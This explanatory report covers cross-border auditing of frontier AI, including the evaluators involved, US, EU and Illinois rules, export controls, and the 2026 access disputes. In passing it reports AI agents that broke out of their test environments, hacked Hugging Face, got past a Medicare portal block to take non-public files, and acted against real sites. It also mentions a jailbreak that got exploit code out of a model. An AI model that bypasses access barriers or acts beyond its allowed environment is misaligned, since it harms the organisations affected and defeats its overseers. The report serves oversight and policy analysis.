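# International audits of frontier AI: who may inspect whose systems across borders

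## What is an AI audit, and what makes one international?

In an AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check an AI developer's systems, practices and claims against a standard. The audit is international when the auditor, the authority that ordered it, the place where the work is done or the people who rely on the result belong to a different country from the developer. The practice is young, and people use its terms loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes definitions of the main terms as part of a plan for examining the leading AI companies.

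### Models, tests and audits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier without anyone changing it. Only a few companies build such models, most of them in the United States and China.

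Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer owns. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets customers send inputs to those servers and receive outputs. Others publish the weights. Outsiders can test a published model without permission, but they can learn little from the files about how the company trained it or why managers thought it was safe to release.

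Three activities are easy to confuse, and the risk that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack shows how they differ.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. Its staff give an AI agent (a model equipped to work through many steps with software tools) a task such as finding a protected piece of data (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (summarised in Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours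 to cross, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true or a commitment has been kept. Suppose a developer announces that it ran a test of this kind before release and that the model failed to finish. A verifier may be able to check this without repeating the test, using records that show which version of the model the staff tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts they allowed and whether they left any results out. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to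 tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A true claim may still describe a poor test, and verifying the claim alone would not reveal that.

An audit examines a company's whole safety process. Auditors would ask who chose the cyber tests and what threat they were meant to address, who had the power to delay the release, and whether anyone acted on the results. They would also examine how well the company guards its weights and how its own staff use versions that are never sold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and governance records and to interview employees. They warn against "abstraction error", their term for testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the entire company.

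An audit also needs a standard to measure the company against, and companies currently write part of that standard themselves. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), an Australian government page on the findings of the International AI Safety Report, says that twelve companies published their own frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and describes implementation as mixed. An auditor could check whether each company keeps its promises, but would need a standard from outside the companies to judge whether those promises are adequate.

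Brundage and colleagues discuss private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. In a cross-border setting, the term "auditor" also has to cover government bodies, because the outside party is often one.

### The parties, and how an audit crosses a border

A cross-border audit has four parties. The developer builds the model and holds the evidence. The home state is the country where the developer is based and subject to local law. A market state is a country, or the European Union, where the developer offers a model built elsewhere. The auditor may come from either state or from a third. One country can fill several of these roles. For example, the United States is the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a market state for any Chinese model on sale there.

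An audit is most plainly international when the auditor and the organisation being audited are from different countries, as when British officials test American models. An American organisation can also review a British one. After a security incident during its testing in July 2026, Britain's AISI announced that it intended to have METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, review what had gone wrong.

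The commissioning authority can also be the only foreign party. If a European regulator hired a Californian firm to examine a Californian company, the auditors and the company's staff might all be American, but a regulator in Brussels would order the audit and receive the report.

The location of an audit affects whose law covers the data and whether anything sensitive leaves the country. Inspectors can travel to the developer's offices, log in from abroad to servers in the home state, or run the tests on their own machines, as AISI did in July.

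Finally, an audit may be domestic in every respect until someone abroad uses the result. For example, an American firm might audit an American company for its American insurers, and an Australian ministry might then read the report before buying the product. Although no foreigner has inspected anything, the ministry is relying on an audit that it did not order or set the standard for.

Distinguishing between these is useful because an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others. A government that refuses to give foreigners access to a model's weights might not object to sending them a summary of what its own auditors found.

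### Why countries without a frontier developer want assurance

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. Those two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems, and the cost of building the most advanced systems multiplies by two to three and a half each year. A dependent state can still decide how its hospitals and ministries use a model, and can run published models on its own hardware, but on their analysis it cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The decisions that shape a model's dangerous abilities and the precautions around them are therefore made outside the dependent state's jurisdiction.

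Domestic testing fills part of the gap. According to the Australian Government, the country's AI Safety Institute has begun safety testing of frontier systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) puts the institute's budget at A$30 million over four years, against about A$120 million a year for its British counterpart, which is roughly sixteen times as much per year. More money alone would not solve the problem, because an institute that can only query a finished model learns nothing directly about the company's internal practices. Countries in this position have good reason to want evidence gathered by someone with better access, provided they can trust it.

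Audits are only one remedy, and perhaps not the most urgent. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and a government can fix those failings in its own systems whatever a foreign developer does.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. The incident showed that a model could cause trouble abroad before its developer had sold it to anyone. The headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) was typical of the coverage. Woodward and Rogoyski dislike the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. If they are right that the failure was one of containment, testing the finished product would not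 have revealed it. An auditor would have had to examine how the company ran its experiments.

Anthropic found four cases of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) traces them to cyber evaluations in which staff had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. In August, Anthropic itself came across the transcripts containing the fourth while assembling material to share with METR, so preparing for an outside reader revealed a gap in the company's own search. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

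Evaluators have also had accidents. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. It found no resulting real-world harm, but a developer or home state can fairly ask how safely a foreign tester will handle a model with its protections removed.

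An Australian case made foreign oversight a political subject. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to certain information, the agent got around the barrier and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

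The Australian government was angrier about how it was notified than about the data loss. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

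The agent that affected Australia was an internal one, not a product sold there, and it lacked the safeguards of the public models. An audit rule requiring foreign products to pass a test before going on sale would not have covered it.

The episode also shows how hard it is for a government to establish the facts from outside. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, written in September, Marles describes the agent's contact with three other Australian sites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, as apparently "entirely normal". According to the later timeline in Information Age, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted*, relaying the New York Times, does credit an outside group, the oversight lab Transluce, with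 flagging three of four such incidents from May and June, all of which OpenAI confirmed.

Foreign governments concluded that they needed more information. Australia joined more than twenty countries in backing a call for control of frontier models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway had started. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University told The Straits Times that developers should report unauthorised access to government systems within 72 hours and produce an audit trail on request. Bloomberg reported that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

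American agencies had an easier time. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on websites, including some run by the US government. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company discovered the cases in late September, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Administration officials announced that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. The contrast with Australia is weak evidence because the companies and incidents were different. But Washington was dealing with a developer under its own law, while Australia was still considering whether to make such reporting mandatory.

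### Sovereignty and secrecy

Sovereignty is one of two obstacles for a foreign government that wants to see more. A state has no general right to send inspectors into another, and a home state may treat its strongest models as security assets and control their movement. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In September, according to Bloomberg, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Market states are sovereign too, and may be unwilling to let another country's officials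 decide what is safe enough for their citizens.

The other obstacle is commercial secrecy. A competitor that obtained a developer's weights would have the product, and one that learned its training methods could save years of work. Secrecy can also protect the public. Thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and a detailed account of how a safeguard works helps people break it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential, but think outsiders cannot judge a company's safety without some of them. The risk of a leak grows as auditors move from black-box access, where they see only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where they also see the weights and internal computations. If the auditor is foreign, the developer also has to worry that another government may ask the inspectors what they learned.

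## Who audits whom today?

As of December 2026, most outsiders who examine a frontier model do so with the developer's permission. They don't need it if the developer has published the model's weights. But the European Union has legal powers over models on its market, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

| Auditor | Developer examined | Legal basis | Stage | Depth of access | Who may end it |
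|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Anthropic and other major developers | Voluntary agreements | Before general release | Use of the model, in some tests with safeguards off | Either side; the US government has also asked developers to hold models back |
| CAISI (United States) | OpenAI and Anthropic, under agreements from 2024 | Non-binding memoranda | Before and after release | Use of the model, in some tests with safeguards off | Either side |
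| US government, under an order of June 2026 | Companies that opt in | Executive order, with voluntary participation | Before release | Unpublished | The company, by not taking part; the president, by revoking the order |
| AI Office (European Union) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | AI Act | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Evaluation under legal powers | EU lawmakers |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Anthropic, among others | The developer's consent | Whenever the developer agrees, including after an incident | Whatever the developer shares | Either side |
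| External auditors under the White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Voluntary pledge; hiring due by 31 December | Training and deployment | Unspecified | The company |
| Anyone with enough hardware | Developers that publish their weights | No permission needed | After publication | Weights, but no company records | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Independent auditors, from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Illinois's SB 315 | Every year | Records, including unredacted documents | Illinois lawmakers, or Congress by overriding the state |

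### How AISI and CAISI got in

At the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models, but they still needed companies to provide them. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reports that both companies signed memoranda of understanding in August 2024 with the institute, now called CAISI, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST. The institute would receive their models before and after public release, evaluate their capabilities and help to reduce the risks. It also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, since the two countries had agreed that April to develop tests together.

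Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said when the American deals were announced that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That model came out in June 2024, so the British government examined it about two months before Anthropic signed with its own government, the United States.

The memoranda are not legally binding. A company that has signed one can withhold a model, hand it over too late for serious testing or release it against the testers' advice, and the testers cannot penalize it. They also cannot use the memorandum to make the company open its training records or let them interview staff.

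Companies have reasons to take part. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued in July 2026 that testing gives them a credential to cite and a defence against the charge that nobody oversees them. They may also prefer testing to the alternatives. On the day OpenAI signed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". Jackson took the remark as a dig at a Californian safety bill that, unlike the memorandum, carried penalties. Clark's stated reason was that the institute's expertise would help Anthropic find risks before deployment.

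Private evaluators also need the developer's consent. Anthropic chose to gather transcripts of its cyber incidents for METR in August 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access closer to an employee's and can see much more, but still needs an invitation.

### The Commission's talks in May 2026

In May 2026, the European Commission's access to a new model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, depended on an offer from its developer, OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but could not yet say whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or the Commission department responsible for digital policy would use the access.

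Talks with Anthropic were going more slowly. They concerned Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had set off that spring's debate about AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic had limited the model to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. After "four to five meetings", Regnier would not speculate on whether the talks would lead to access. AISI had already tested the model directly, which no EU body had done.

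The public record doesn't establish that Anthropic refused the Commission access to Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question. He also gave no details of how EU bodies would keep such a model secure, though a developer withholding it from the public had good reason to want them. OpenAI's offer was also limited. It would have let officials monitor the model's deployment and take up security concerns, which is much less than examining how the company makes its safety decisions.

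The Commission was also negotiating in May without its full legal powers. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission's authority to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers had begun on 2 August. The May talks are therefore good evidence of what the regulator of a large market can get by asking, but much weaker evidence of what the EU can get now.

### Voluntary review and self-policing in the United States

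The US government introduced two further voluntary arrangements in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered a voluntary regime under which the government could examine frontier models before release. Lawfare reported in October that the government could get access up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

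Outsiders know little else about the terms. In August the administration told a few technology firms that it would not publish the framework, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. Companies that were not at the meeting worried that some firms would refuse to join without knowing the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Whether he is right is hard to judge while the text is secret. But the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in the same month as the order, so a company might reasonably doubt that it could decline a review without consequences.

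The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, concerns how companies check themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers. A developer should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

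Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they "have to self-police", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document creates no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The document also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The article still considers the signatures somewhat significant because the companies have publicly accepted that management should not be the only judge of its own controls.

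The companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. It must also announce by then how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

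A company can meet the 31 December deadline for hiring external safety auditors by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines also fall in an awkward order, since auditors may arrive a month before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check, which it will write itself.

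### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to state officials. For violations, including failing to have the audit done, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. California and New York also have frontier safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts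 Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The developer will have to give the auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the audit clause. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes its complaint that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a serious problem, and the Act only partly avoids it, because the required report covers a company's compliance but not whether its promises are good enough.

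The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require two kinds of audit. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to hire a third party each year to audit compliance with their own frameworks. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

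A verification organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because unreleased models caused several of the past year's worst incidents. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model.

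The bill defines a frontier model using the same threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations, which officials could raise by regulation but not lower. This is a weakness because if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If the bill passed as introduced, it would also override state rules on third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who worked with Obernolte on the wider legislative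 package, names SB 315 among the laws targeted. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit is due.

### Could a foreign auditor qualify?

Nothing made public about these American arrangements expressly bars foreign auditors. The accord lets each company choose its auditor. Among Illinois's requirements for auditors, Levi and colleagues list demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions screening for conflicts of interest, but neither mentions nationality. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, expected "large international accounting firms" to do some of the work, alongside small specialist firms.

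The FRONTIER Act sets no nationality, ownership or location requirement for either kind of auditor. It defines a verification organisation as one operating in interstate "or foreign" commerce, and it requires independence only from the AI industry. A foreign applicant could still be refused a licence. The Commerce Department would write the licensing rules, which must cover an applicant's funding sources, so officials could raise concerns there about a foreign state's money. Developers could also restrict how an annual auditor handles material to protect American national security, for instance by requiring review on their premises.

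Under the June framework, by contrast, the US government does the reviewing. The framework's text is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it allows foreign evaluators.

Export controls could matter more than any of these provisions. The licence rule that Anthropic faced in June would have treated a British or German auditor like any other foreign person. An auditor could meet every condition in an audit law and still need a licence to access the model.

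Even without that obstacle, admitting a foreign audit firm would not give foreign governments the same access. Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the auditor and American officials receive the report. A ministry in Canberra or Nairobi would get the redacted version from the company's website. That could still be useful, and more than most governments have now, but the ministry could not question the auditor or find out what the company had redacted.

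### Law, goodwill and nationality

The legal duties depend mainly on where a company does business. The AI Act covers American providers because they offer models in Europe. Illinois bases its thresholds on computing power and revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would cover any sufficiently large developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce. As written, the FRONTIER Act would also require a big Chinese company selling in the United States to hire an auditor. It is unclear whether American officials could enforce that against a company whose staff and servers are in China.

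Voluntary access has followed nationality more closely, with Britain as the one large exception. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, and so are the companies that signed with CAISI in 2024. AISI and CAISI have tested a Chinese model, but this did not give them access to the company's internal operations. Britain gained access to Anthropic's models before the American government had an agreement, and to Mythos while the EU was still holding meetings.

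AISI's early start, large budget and technical staff probably helped. Good relations between London and Washington may have mattered too, but one case is not enough to separate these explanations. Britain's position is also insecure, which matters to any government hoping to copy it. AISI's voluntary agreements gave it no legal right to object when the US government asked developers in September to hold new models back.

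Most states have neither a law that reaches the developers nor an invitation from them. Accascina asks why an assurance available to two countries should not be available to the other 191. That count is somewhat high, since EU members can rely on the AI Office and Australia has begun testing models of its own. But a typical government in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia can test a model only after its release, and can examine its internals only if the developer has published the weights. For the strongest closed models, it has to rely on what the company or the British or US government decides to publish. It may also have to wait longer to use them. Accascina notes that when the Commerce Department began to let Anthropic's most capable model back into service after the June suspension, it started with roughly a hundred institutions, all American.

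## Can a company's home government keep foreign auditors out?

A government can keep foreign auditors away from a model that exists only on servers in its own territory. The United States did this by legal order in June 2026, and in September it asked companies to keep foreign auditors out. A government has no similar control over a model whose weights are already public.

### The June directive

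On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI had already examined both. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister describes AISI as one of only a handful of organisations with access before release.

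Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could write the same code, including much weaker ones. The administration considered the matter more serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

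On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the licence order that led it to switch both models off worldwide. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter covered any "foreign person", wherever they were, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

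Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the letter as allowing Commerce to reimpose controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

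Nothing suggests that Lutnick meant to target foreign testers, but the order covered them because it made no exception for allied governments. A British team halfway through an audit that Friday would have lost access to the model within hours, regardless of the terms of its agreement with Anthropic.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without AISI having tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most powerful model, before its public release.

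In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. So Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but that does not fully explain the decision. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to American organisations, and AISI was still allowed to test it.

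AISI's accident in July may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to withhold the new model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI recorded in that test. But Anthropic gave no reason for the decision, and in September it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. European officials were therefore examining a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

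On 24 September, Politico reported that the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026), Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. The request probably explains the treatment of Mythos 5.1, but the public record does not show when officials first made it.

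On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy, and Rozen relayed the story for Reuters. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would retain access to the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

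### Why an informal request was enough

The June letter was binding, but the September request carried no penalty, and no published rule would have made it an offence for OpenAI to give AISI a new model. The president's June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without a statute, because courts would quickly have blocked it.

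The companies nevertheless had good reason to comply, because they had just seen Lutnick use an "is informed" letter, by which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had mostly used such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

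In late June, with Anthropic's models still offline, the cyber director's office had also joined the White House science office in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, as Axios first reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

Anthropic had a further reason to stay on good terms with officials. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that the government was approving the partner lists for the most sensitive models. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the government to widen access. It had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Refusing the White House could have put partner approvals, wider access and the share sale at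 risk. Turning AISI away broke no contract because their agreement was voluntary.

Adam Thierer has complained about de facto licensing, as has the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The events of September strengthen that complaint, although the companies may have partly agreed with the policy. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and set out in statute.

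A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. AISI would have struggled to bring a similar case in September, because it had no order to overturn and no legal right to the models.

### When showing a model to a foreigner counts as an export

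Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad.

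If a developer let auditors work directly with export-controlled model weights at its San Francisco office, showing the weights to a British inspector from AISI would be an export to Britain, even if the files never left the room. An American audit firm would face the same problem if its team included a French citizen on a temporary visa, but not if that person had a green card. Holding the audit on the developer's premises makes theft harder, but it doesn't remove the need for a licence.

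This reasoning works best for weights, which Rozenshtein calls the actual technology item. It is much weaker for an auditor who only sends prompts through an API. A Mayer Brown article in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

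Commerce could reply that a user can extract much of what matters without seeing the weights. In distillation, for example, someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. But the Harvard Law Review essay points to a precedent that weakens this argument. The deemed-export rule leaves out the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick lifted the directive's controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left the question unsettled.

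Another theory would extend the controls to the auditor's results. The regulations define technology broadly enough that a model's answers might qualify if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not rely on this theory. If officials adopted it, an auditor who got a model to write a working exploit, which is the kind of output cyber evaluations test for, might need a licence to send the transcript home.

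### Which rules apply to weights now

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the only American rule on model weights and began to rescind it, but had not finished by the spring of 2026. Several accounts of the June dispute nevertheless state that the administration rescinded the rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026, then withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect until the department finished replacing it (*U.S.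 Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

A developer that gives weights to a foreign auditor is therefore relying on Commerce's promise not to enforce export rules against the transfer. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export statute, so a later administration could still bring one over transfers made today.

Even if Commerce enforced the rule, many audits could go ahead. The rule exempts models with published weights, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another exception lets companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights anywhere not under an arms embargo. The rule also sets strict security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad. Under these terms, an American developer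 could probably have sent weights to a secure British laboratory, though not to a Chinese one.

The June directive was stricter than the rule because it covered allies and mere use of the model. It is no longer in force, but Commerce could send a similar letter to any developer at any time. A foreign auditor planning a six-month engagement can protect against that only by getting a licence in advance.

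### Washington's reasons and Britain's reply

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the September request. One was to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners. This is a reasonable concern. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous until someone fixes them, and it could leak from each new organization that receives it. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a cautious American official might still want the flaws fixed before sharing the model.

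The argument supports only a limited delay, and it is weaker for some models than others. Mythos 5.1 was already in use at several American organisations when AISI was shut out, so a small team of government testers would have added little to the risk of a leak. Many other new models go on general sale within weeks, so keeping them from AISI would protect American systems only briefly.

If AISI had to go second and US agencies used the full 30 days before release that the June framework reportedly allows, AISI would have no time to test a model before the public got it. Ticong notes that developers can still change safeguards during this period. CAISI could also easily become a bottleneck, even with help from US security agencies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that CAISI would receive about $10 million this year, while the British government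 has backed AISI with £360 million.

The official also defended the policy by saying that "they're American companies" and that the US had followed it with every new frontier model. The companies' nationality gives Washington authority over them, but it does not show that keeping British testers out makes anyone safer. Outsiders also cannot check whether the policy was as consistent as the official claimed. AISI tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits the claim only if American agencies had finished with the models first.

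Britain replied that the risks cross national borders. The Medicare case supports this, but it doesn't follow that Britain should test the models itself, because the United States could agree and offer to send Britain the results of its own tests.

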